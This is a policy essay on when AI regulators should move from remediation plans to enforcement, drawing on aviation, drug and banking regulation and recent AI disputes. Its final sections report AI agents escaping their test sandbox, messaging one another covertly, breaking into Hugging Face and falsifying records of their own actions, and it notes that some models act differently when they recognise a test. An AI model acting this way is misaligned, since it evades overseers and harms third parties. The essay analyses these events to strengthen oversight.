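Bowman's concern about long lists is a good reason to rank findings, but a weaker reason to require more proof before opening one, especially in AI. If a developer skips a test, the regulator would often need the result of that test to show that skipping it could be expected to cause material harm. The regulator could instead open the finding on the evidence it has, label it by severity, and tell the developer which three findings to fix first.

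### Boeing's plan and the production cap

The FAA gave Boeing a much stronger reason to finish its plan. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and audited the factory for six weeks. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on how it built the aircraft, the New York Times reported that March.

On 28 February 2024 the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for dealing with its "systemic" quality problems. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May, promising more training, simpler instructions for mechanics, closer checks on suppliers and easier ways for employees to report problems.

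Boeing and the FAA agreed to track six measures:

- the share of employees who were proficient at their jobs
- hours spent repairing faults in fuselages that suppliers had delivered
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework on each aircraft
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory
- defects found between then and the final checks before delivery

Most of these measures change long before an accident would happen. Unfinished work is a good example, because mechanics who complete a job out of sequence may have to reopen something colleagues have already closed and inspected. The 2024 blowout happened because bolts were left out during this kind of work. The measures can also mislead, because recorded rework falls both when the factory improves and when inspectors write down fewer faults. The FAA therefore kept more of its own inspectors in the factory and met Boeing's managers every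 week to review progress.

In October 2025, almost 21 months after imposing the cap, the FAA raised it from 38 to 42 aircraft a month. The cap had made little difference for much of that time, because a strike and Boeing's own slowdown kept production below 38. It mattered more once production recovered. If each aircraft brings in about $50 million, building four more a month adds $2.4 billion a year in revenue. By comparison, the fine the FAA proposed in September 2025 for safety violations around the time of the blowout was $3.1 million.

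An earlier plan with a much smaller penalty attached went badly. In 2015 Boeing paid the FAA $12 million to settle a series of cases and promised to improve its compliance over five years. In 2021 it paid another $5.4 million, a small sum for a company of its size, because it had not kept that promise.

Nobody can tell from one company how much of the later improvement came from the FAA's production cap, because Boeing also had a new chief executive, impatient customers and the memory of two crashes. The FAA's performance was also uneven. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded that the agency's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

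In AI, a natural equivalent of a production cap is to hold back the developer's next release. Customers keep the model they already use, and the developer has a strong reason to finish the repair. But like the cap, a hold on future releases does nothing about faults in products already in use. The FAA dealt with those faults separately, by grounding the aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

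### From inspection to consent decree

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a longer series of steps. The table shows the usual path for a drug factory, though the FDA can skip steps if the danger is serious.

| Step | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | Inspectors leave a list of the faults they saw | 15 working days to reply, if the company wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter |
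| Warning letter | The FDA publishes the violations and asks for a plan | 15 working days to reply with completed steps, planned steps and dates |
| Close-out letter | The FDA confirms the repair, usually after inspecting again | None |
| Consent decree | A court approves a binding agreement, which may stop production until an outside expert and the FDA are satisfied | Dates set in the decree |

An FDA warning letter carries no fine, but it can still be expensive. The FDA may refuse to approve new drugs from the factory until the company fixes the violations, and it can block imports if the factory is abroad. As with Boeing, the company's future products depend on whether it fixes its existing problems.

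The deadlines apply only to the replies, so a company can answer within 15 days and then take years to make the repairs. The Indian drug company Ranbaxy received a warning letter in June 2006 and two more in September 2008, when the FDA also blocked imports of more than 30 of its drugs. The consent decree came only in January 2012.

Even then the violations continued at other factories. In January 2014 inspectors found that staff at Ranbaxy's Toansa plant had retested failed materials until they got an acceptable result, without reporting the failures. This time the FDA stopped the plant from supplying the American market only 12 days after the inspection, because the decree let it add factories without starting a new case. A regulator can save a lot of time by writing such a power into the first binding agreement.

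A violation like the one at Toansa is an obvious risk in AI evaluations. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, it has about an 89% chance of reporting a pass. A plan that requires a new test should also require the developer to report every attempt.

Consent decrees can set penalties for delay in advance. Over about four years, the FDA carried out 13 inspections at four factories owned by the drug company Schering-Plough and kept finding significant violations. In 2002 the company agreed to pay $500 million and to repair its factories on a fixed schedule, with further payments of up to $15,000 a day for steps it missed.

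These cases are famous, and companies that quietly fix their faults after one letter attract less attention. A 2017 review by the US health department's Inspector General covered a wider group, examining what the FDA did after it found significant violations at food factories. In almost half the cases the FDA had not gone back within a year to check, and in 17% it had not gone back at all. Some factories had still not corrected the violations, and without a visit the FDA could not tell them from those that had made the corrections they had promised.

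### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has the same weakness as the FDA's deadlines. It would set a deadline for the largest developers to describe a repair, but not to finish it.

Suppose that on 1 March an independent verifier sends a developer and the Under Secretary for AI Security a report which finds that the developer's network tests are too easy. The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommended repairs. If it uses all that time, the verifier has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March, 30 days after the report, the developer must send the government a response that includes the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

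The verifier's next regular report might not be due until 1 September, since the bill requires one only every six months. The Under Secretary could order an earlier check on the repairs at any time. The verifier must also file an extra report within seven days of concluding that the recommended repairs are no longer adequate, or that the developer's account of them is no longer accurate. After that report, the developer has seven days to answer the verifier, the verifier has another seven to give its opinion, and the government must receive both within 21 days.

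The early dates are useful because they force the developer to commit while the problem is fresh. They are also realistic, because two weeks is long enough to plan most repairs but too short to make many of them. But the verifier can judge only the developer's intentions at that point, and Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having good intentions.

The penalties make the problem worse. A developer that sends its response 14 days late could owe up to $14 million, because the bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day. But a developer that replies on time and truthfully says it will do nothing would not obviously break any rule in that part of the bill. The verifier would call this inadequate and the public would probably hear about it, but the government could use its emergency power only if a catastrophe were imminent.

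Regulations might fill the gap. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase is in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, so a developer could argue that it covers only the verifiers' own faults. Another route is the developer's safety framework, which the bill requires the developer to follow. If the developer writes the repair into its framework, failing to carry it out becomes a violation and the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance, but a reluctant developer would leave the repair out.

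Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and has long promoted independent verifiers, has asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent". The simplest tool would be to require a verifier-approved completion date for every corrective action and treat a missed date as a violation. The verifier should be able to extend a date in writing for a good reason, so that an honest delay doesn't lead to a daily fine.

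The timetable may change before Congress votes, because Representative Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What should wait until the repair is finished?

A developer that hasn't finished fixing a problem can carry on as usual or postpone some of its plans. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice for companies that voluntarily hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. A company could postpone, for example, training a model, using it internally, releasing it to the public, publishing its weights or enabling new abilities.

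The paper considers three policies. The company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. None of them stops all development. Doing so would rarely make sense, because engineers may need to train or run a model to repair it.

Suppose a review finds three gaps. The developer skipped a network test, too many employees can copy the model's weights, and a risk summary went online two weeks late. If the developer can launch before fixing any of them, it keeps its launch date but has little reason to fix the gaps quickly. If it must comply fully first, a remaining paperwork fault could delay the launch without improving safety. If it must first fix only the gaps in key areas, and those areas are the test and access to the weights, the late summary won't delay the launch.

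Homewood and colleagues suggest that even the most ambitious companies delay actions only for the key areas. They want a company to decide before the review which areas are key and which actions it would delay. This is sensible, because a company that chooses afterwards will be tempted to decide that whatever it failed wasn't important. They would also let the company disregard findings it disagrees with. That may be necessary to persuade a company to volunteer, but a regulator can't leave the decision to the company. It should hear the company's objections and then decide for itself, or let an independent verifier decide.

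The paper acknowledges that delaying a launch creates a different problem, because a developer that loses money every day will be tempted by a quick, inadequate fix. Suppose a hurried repair fails half the time and a careful one fails 10% of the time. If the reviewer catches half of the failed repairs, the chance that the developer launches with the fault still there is 25% after a hurried repair and 5% after a careful one. If the reviewer catches every failed repair, hurrying doesn't increase this risk. The more a regulator's delay costs the developer, the more the regulator should spend on checking repairs.

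The paper suggests making promises easier to check by translating each one into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a developer promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. Reviewers usually test a random sample of controls, but if four of a developer's 40 controls are broken, a sample of ten has about a 30% chance of missing all four. Sampling is reasonable for a routine review, but after a failure the reviewer should test every control connected with it.

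The reviewers also need to be competent. Homewood and colleagues think large accounting firms have the most experience of compliance reviews but know little about AI, so they suggest pairing one with a firm that evaluates AI models. Even a good compliance review won't show whether the framework itself is weak, so the regulator should ask for a separate judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate.

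### When a plan should give way to enforcement

The most urgent sign that a remediation plan is failing is that it no longer keeps people safe while the developer fixes the problem. If someone defeats the interim safeguard, or attackers start using a similar model, the regulator should restrict the developer's model the same day, even if the developer has met every deadline.

The regulator can reasonably extend a missed deadline once if the developer gave early notice, explained the cause and kept the interim safeguard working. A second extension for the same step should require new facts. Otherwise the developer can delay the fix for months by asking for a few weeks at a time, even though the regulator never decided to tolerate the problem.

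A failed repair is stronger evidence than a late one that a remediation plan isn't working. If an outside evaluator finds that a repair the developer called finished doesn't work, the developer may have misunderstood the cause, and the regulator should ask for a new diagnosis as well as another attempt. If the same fault then returns, or appears in another product as it did at Ranbaxy, the regulator should issue a binding order. It should also issue one if open findings with a common cause keep accumulating, because another plan would only add to them.

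A regulator should stop relying on a remediation plan as soon as it finds that the developer has been dishonest. A plan depends on the developer's reports, and the regulator can't trust those reports if the developer hides failed tests or loosens the criteria for success without telling the regulator. The regulator should then send its own evaluators, take over the test of whether the plan is complete, and seek a penalty for the deception.

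A developer that looks properly for the cause of one fault will often find others, so its list of problems may grow before it shrinks. New problems don't in themselves show that the plan is failing. If the regulator escalates whenever the list grows, the developer will stop looking for problems.

A regulator can move from a remediation plan to enforcement without starting again, by copying the unfinished steps into a binding order with the same tests and a daily penalty for delay. The engineers carry on with the same repair, but their managers can no longer postpone it without penalty.

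## Should the response be fixed in advance?

A remediation plan can state in advance what will happen if a company misses a deadline. Legislators can do the same for a whole industry by naming a measurable event and the response that must follow it. A trigger like this leaves officials less room to delay, but the response will be wrong whenever the measurement is misleading. Officials can instead judge each case, but this works only if they are competent, independent and willing to act. American banking regulators have tried both approaches, and their experience supports combining them.

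### How American banking got its triggers

When interest rates rose around 1980, American savings institutions had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old fixed-rate mortgages. Most institutions were losing money in 1981. Many became insolvent, but regulators let them stay open and relaxed the capital rules, hoping that lower interest rates would rescue them. Members of Congress also pressed for leniency for institutions in their districts.

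Waiting was expensive because the owners of an insolvent institution have little left to lose. They keep the profit if a risky loan pays off, and the deposit insurer bears the loss if it fails. A history published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) cites an audit that put the total cost of the crisis at $160.1 billion.

Regulators were hesitant with commercial banks too. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. Banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. Officials had chosen the response in each case, so this doesn't prove that the stronger response caused the improvement. GAO recommended "tripwires" that would require regulators to act when they found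 specific unsafe practices.

Congress adopted a narrower version that year, called Prompt Corrective Action. It relies mainly on a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. The table shows two of the ratios that determine a bank's category, from the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022). The leverage ratio compares the bank's highest-quality capital with its total assets, while the other ratio gives riskier assets more weight.

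| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% | At least 5% | None, unless a dividend would make the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% | At least 4% | Limits on some deposits that brokers bring in |
| Undercapitalized | Less than 8% | Less than 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; no dividends; limits on growth |
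| Significantly undercapitalized | Less than 6% | Less than 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one further measure, such as raising new capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Not used | Closure within 90 days, unless regulators document a better course |

A bank must meet every ratio to stay in one of the top two categories. It falls into the bottom category if its tangible equity is 2% or less of its total assets.

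Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $52 million of capital, all of it tangible equity. It loses $15 million on bad loans, so its leverage ratio falls from 5.2% to about 3.8% and it becomes undercapitalized. It must stop paying dividends immediately, and it needs permission to open a branch. The regulator can't accept its plan unless any company that controls the bank guarantees the bank will follow it. If the bank loses another $10 million, its ratio falls to about 2.8% and it becomes significantly undercapitalized. If it then loses $8 million more, it has $19 million of capital against $967 million of assets, just under 2%, and the 90-day period begins.

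The system leaves the regulator some discretion. For banks in the two lowest categories, the law presumes that the regulator will require new capital, restrict dealings with affiliated companies and limit the interest the bank pays on deposits. But the regulator can omit any of these measures that it determines would not serve the law's purpose. After offering a hearing, it can also treat a bank as one category worse than its capital level alone would put it because of unsafe practices, but it can't move a bank into the bottom category this way.

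### A trigger that came too late

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of these rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell below the capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

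Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the thresholds. The median loss to the fund was 29.1% of assets for these banks and 27.7% for those that had gone through the process. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

The main problem was that capital is a lagging measure. When borrowers stop paying, a bank's managers postpone recognising the losses, and its capital falls only when the losses reach the accounts. Nearly half of the banks that went through the process and failed did so after two or fewer quarters below the thresholds. The Federal Reserve's inspector general and colleagues from other agencies reviewed the process and concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). But the rules relied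 too heavily on capital, and the economy had declined very suddenly.

Regulators' judgement worked no better before the triggers applied. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. GAO found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before a bank crossed a threshold or failed. They had the information and power to act sooner but were not required to.

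These figures understate the value of triggers in one respect, because they cover only banks that got into trouble. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Regulators also said the law helped state officials close failing banks despite heavy pressure to keep them open.

An earlier trigger would catch more failing banks but also more healthy ones. In GAO's model, a typical bank had about a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. If its share of bad loans rose by one standard deviation, that chance rose to 7.8%. This is a useful warning, but about 92% of such banks would still survive the year. Closing them all would be unjustified, but regulators could reasonably send examiners or stop dividends, because a mistake there would do little damage. The law should therefore attach mild, reversible responses to early triggers and save severe ones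 for later triggers with fewer false alarms.

GAO recommended in 2011 that bank regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. In 2023, GAO told Congress that the regulators had considered the idea but not adopted it (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). By then, Silicon Valley Bank had failed with 31 open findings. *Bank Supervision* (GAO, 2024) reported that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a finding to enforcement were often unclear, which may have caused delay. The Federal Reserve agreed to write clearer procedures with measurable criteria, but had not done so when GAO reported again in November 2024.

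### The case for judgement

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, which is one reason to rely on people's judgment instead. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a system modelled on bank supervision. The law would forbid companies to train models using more than a set amount of computation unless they accepted government supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings, question employees at any level and ask for more information whenever something looked wrong.

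Supervisors would have discretion over how to respond. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where the worst dangers are still speculative, because the government can learn about them before it writes detailed rules. A supervisor inside a company might also hear about a model's new ability months before the public does.

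In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only if it can achieve the regulator's goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He argues that frontier AI meets these conditions.

A stronger version would give each major developer a permanent team of supervisors who receive information continuously. Two American regulators already work roughly this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team that knows a company well is harder to mislead and can notice danger between releases, for example when a developer starts using an unreleased model for its own research. Such teams are expensive, so they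 make sense only where an accident would do great harm and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI probably meets both conditions.

However, close observation doesn't guarantee action. Examiners had placed most of the failing banks on watch lists and still hesitated. A permanent team may hesitate more, because its members see the same managers every week and may hope to work for them one day. Wills accepts that this danger, known as regulatory capture, is acute where companies pay far more than governments do. Bank supervisors reduce it partly through "horizontal" reviews, which examine the same issue at several banks at once. An AI regulator's team that had grown used to one developer's weak containment would find it harder to defend after seeing a rival's stronger containment.

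Discretion also makes responses inconsistent. Two supervisory teams may treat the same skipped test differently, and a developer can't easily tell whether its team was strict for a good reason. Wills lists further risks, including supervisors who obstruct useful products, a remit that keeps growing, and thieves who target the regulator because it holds the developers' secrets.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that officials could misuse safety reports to spy on developers' abilities, force them to help intelligence services or punish companies that have fallen out of favour. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, and make the government's powers expire unless legislators renew them.

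### Which AI measures could work as triggers?

Mehta's paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, also contains the most detailed proposal for AI triggers. The proposal covers models that developers use internally and has two layers. In the first, developers, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden faults to a government clearing house. Officials there pass each report to a specialist group, such as one for cyberattacks, that has agreed in advance on its first steps. Those might include isolating a network or withdrawing access.

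The second layer resembles bank capital rules, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. A developer with a riskier model would have to do more testing, accept more independent audits or release more slowly. Three measures would determine how strict these requirements are.

The first measure, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It is the product *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is the computation used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where *A* = 1 for the most autonomous model in the industry and *R* = 1 for the most widely deployed.

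Because the scale is relative, a model's score can fall even though the model is exactly as dangerous as before. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 0.5, which gives a score of 5 × 10²⁵. If a rival then builds a model that is twice as autonomous, the first model's autonomy falls to 0.5 and its score halves. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps pace with the industry, but a fixed scale would be safer for a trigger.

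The score also approaches zero for a model isolated from other systems. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach once a model's ability passes a certain level, and would recalculate the score when the model's connections change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so the minimum would need to be high enough to allow for failed isolation.

The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. An hour by a fully independent tester counts as 1 with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 with only the ordinary customer interface. A low total means stricter requirements, so developers would have a reason to give outsiders more access. But they could also raise the total by paying for repetitive testing. Mehta says that the weights are placeholders and that a pilot should discount duplicated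 work.

The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in long tasks. Its weakness is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Mehta expects developers to manipulate all three measures, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. International banking rules now limit how much a bank can gain by using its own model. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank's model can't reduce the figure below $72.5 billion. Mehta similarly proposes using a standard table to score AI models, publishing the developer's own score beside the standard one, and letting outsiders audit both.

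His measures of past testing and growth would set the normal level of precaution, but a model that crossed a danger threshold announced beforehand would face tighter controls at once. He also proposes a public index of how fast abilities are growing across the industry. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index, but could decide against tightening the rules if it gave reasons.

The proposal includes no experiments, and Mehta acknowledges its limits. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but AI has no such accounts, so his scores are estimates based on other estimates. A regulator that used them could look rigorous while learning little.

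Simpler events would make better triggers for now. The table compares some candidates by how they could fail and what response each could support.

| Trigger | How it could mislead | Response it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training computation | Better methods produce more capable models from the same amount | Registration and supervision |
| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Weak testing, a model that recognises the test, or a test that has become too easy | An outside evaluation before release |
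| Missed date for a promised test, report or repair | The delay may be harmless | A hold on the next release until the developer finishes |
| Agent that gets out of its test environment | Nobody may notice or report it, and harm may already have happened | A pause in similar tests until the developer finds the cause |

A missed deadline is the most useful of these triggers. It doesn't depend on a disputed theory of AI risk, it usually comes before any harm, and a developer can avoid the response by doing the work on time. Regulators should still make exceptions for trivial delays, such as a late summary of a completed test. Test scores are more informative, but regulators would have to replace the tests as models improve, so the law should let them update the list of tests without a legislative vote.

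### Can the AI Office rely on judgement?

The European Commission's AI Office has wide discretion and few people to exercise it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

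The EU AI Office would need about 150 people, more than its entire staff, to give each of the ten or so leading developers a team of 15, as the Federal Reserve did for the largest banks. Its safety team could supply fewer than four people per company, even if they did nothing else. Christoph (2026) adds in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

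Shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it in an open letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system would lose credibility unless the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the most capable models without waiting for a major incident.

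The office also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so any fine under the AI Act could become part of a trade dispute. A published trigger would help the Commission show that it hasn't singled out an American company, because every developer whose agents escape would face the same investigation.

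The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of what to expect. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year, but Christoph argues that companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. It issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

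Another case under the same law moved much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a TikTok app that paid users rewards for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok voluntarily suspended it within days, and in August the Commission made the company's promise to withdraw it binding. This is good evidence for dialogue, though it took place under a credible and immediate threat.

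The argument for starting with dialogue is strongest when a regulator is new. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The office's staff have much to learn, and engineers will explain more in a meeting than lawyers will in a formal reply. A fine that the EU courts later cancelled could damage the office more than waiting a few months would. Binding commitments can also get a problem fixed without years of litigation.

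Christoph warns, however, that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation. The best answer is to give each dialogue an end date. The office could give a developer 30 days to offer specific commitments, and open proceedings if the developer doesn't. It could also use its powers early without imposing fines, since evaluating a model would be just as clear a signal and would teach the office's staff more.

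### Presumptions with written reasons

The most promising compromise between fixing the response in advance and leaving the choice to officials borrows from lesser-known parts of the banking rules. The regulator publishes its usual response to each kind of failure, and officials must follow it unless they explain in writing why another response would be better.

Prompt Corrective Action already treats the worst cases this way, letting officials be lenient only if they keep defending the decision under their own names. A regulator that wants to keep a bank open more than 90 days after it becomes critically undercapitalized must document its reasons and get the FDIC's agreement. The exception expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the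 category, the regulator must close it unless the bank meets a strict list of conditions and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that it is viable.

In the hypothetical case of the skipped network test, a published policy could, by default, require the company to disconnect the model from outside networks and run the test within ten days. An official who learned that the company had run an equivalent test could waive both steps in a signed note. If the only reason for the waiver was the company's promise to be careful, a second official would probably refuse to agree. The waiver would lapse after 30 days unless somebody renewed it.

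Deadlines should bind the regulator as well as the company. When the FDIC wants to move a bank to a lower category, the bank normally has 14 days to respond, any hearing must begin within 30 days of the request, and the decision must follow within 60 days after the hearing record closes. If the record closes on the day of the hearing, the process takes at most about 104 days. That is too slow for a dangerous AI model unless a temporary restriction applies in the meantime, but it does limit how long the regulator can delay. The Federal Reserve had no comparable deadline for its unfinished agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

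The drawback of publishing a policy is that developers can work out which failures will bring only a warning. Britain's workplace regulator publishes its method anyway and lets inspectors be stricter or more lenient than it recommends. An AI regulator should do the same, so that a developer that repeatedly commits minor breaches can't expect a warning every time. According to Christoph, the Commission has already promised in its guidelines to place more trust in developers that sign the code of practice and to send more information requests to those that don't. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to question first, but signing the code isn't evidence that a particular model is safe.

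Written reasons also give courts something to review. In EU competition law, the Commission can depart from its published guidelines on fines in a particular case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. The same principle would let an AI developer challenge a response that was harsher than the policy prescribes. The restriction should normally stay in force during the challenge, as it does when a bank asks the FDIC to reconsider its category.

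Courts are much less useful when a regulator does too little. A developer will sue over an order that costs it money, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually don't know that an official granted a waiver, and may have no right to sue if they find out. In banking, inspectors general partly remedy this by reviewing bank failures that cause large losses and publishing what the supervisors knew and did. An AI regulator should face a similar review after any serious incident. It should also publish the number of waivers it grants each year and, once the danger has passed, the reasons for them.

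## How would the criteria apply to recent AI failures?

A regulator that publishes its usual responses must also decide the order in which its officials ask their questions. An official who first considers the developer's good faith may leave a model online when it should be taken down. The procedure below avoids this, although no regulator uses it in this form.

1. Check which law applies and what evidence there is. If another authority has the power to act, tell it the same day.
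2. Contain any harm that could arrive before somebody has finished and checked a repair.
3. Grade the severity of the failure.
4. Decide whether the developer or the regulator chooses the remedy.
5. Adjust the penalty and the level of supervision for the developer's conduct.
6. Set a deadline, and write down what will happen if the developer misses it.

The legal check comes first because a court can cancel an order that has no legal basis. This check should take hours rather than weeks. Containment comes before the severity rating because a full rating takes time, and credible signs of danger are enough for a temporary restriction. Severity comes before conduct so that two developers with the same fault get the same rating, even if one is more cooperative.

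The order matters less for the remedy and the developer's conduct. Officials may need to consider these two together, because a developer that has lied loses much of its claim to design its own repair. They should return to containment whenever new facts suggest that harm is closer than they thought.

### A missing summary of training content

Some of the European Commission's requests of August 2026 went to companies that had neither published the summary of training content that the AI Act requires nor joined the Commission's informal talks. The legal check could end the case for some of these companies, because a developer that put its model on the European market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary. Officials should therefore look up the model's European release date first.

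Regulators should not treat a lack of complaints as strong evidence that a developer is complying. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A company that builds products on a developer's model can complain through a separate channel, and that developer's staff can report it anonymously. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her books can do neither unless she works in the industry.

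A late summary does not require containment. It can delay a copyright claim, but authors can still bring the claim afterwards, so the severity is low unless the developer is hiding something. The Commission has published a template for the summary, so there is little reason to let each developer invent its own format. A reasonable response would be to require the summary within 30 days, follow with a binding order under Article 93, and fine a developer that ignores the order.

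A stricter regulator might seek a fine immediately, because the duty had applied to new models for a year before the Commission could enforce it. A more patient one would first ask why the company had stayed out of the talks. A small firm that never saw the invitation needs advice, while one that declined it has in effect already been warned. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, which would be the right balance for missing summaries.

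### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented allegation under California's SB 53 is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI's defence depends on the model being unable to work independently for long periods. Its evidence was a set of indirect tests that its internal experts reviewed. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had explained how it interpreted the safeguards clause in the safety report it published with the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

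SB 53 clearly covers this dispute, because OpenAI had published the framework and released the model. The severity depends on how autonomous the model was, which has not been established. If it could not work alone for long, the failure is at most an unclear sentence, and the severity is low. If it could, OpenAI had released a model capable of serious cyber harm without a safeguard it had promised, and the severity would be "high". An outside evaluator might settle the question in a few weeks, and OpenAI could switch on the disputed safeguards in the meantime.

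Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether to hold the ambiguity against OpenAI. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same rule would stop developers from gaining by writing vague promises. But the law had been in effect for about five weeks, and OpenAI had disclosed its interpretation on release. A sensible compromise would be to make OpenAI rewrite the clause by a fixed date and hold it to the stricter reading if it didn't. SB 53 doesn't give the Attorney General the power to order this, so he would have to get OpenAI to accept it in exchange for agreeing not to sue.

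### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed weeks of smaller escapes. The table is based on OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left messages for one another | One team saw some of this |
| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded an internal software service; OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its tests | Security leaders knew of the intrusion but not of the messages |
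| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | No alert had reached its security team |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | Not yet that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection and disclosed its role | The main facts |

Independent investigators confirmed much of what happened in the middle of these events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also did not assess the planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence that the problem is fixed.

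#### Which law applied?

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was hurt, and KQED says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion, which is in the clause about models that deceive their developers, covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. California could argue that this was deception and that the exclusion does not cover it, but it would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

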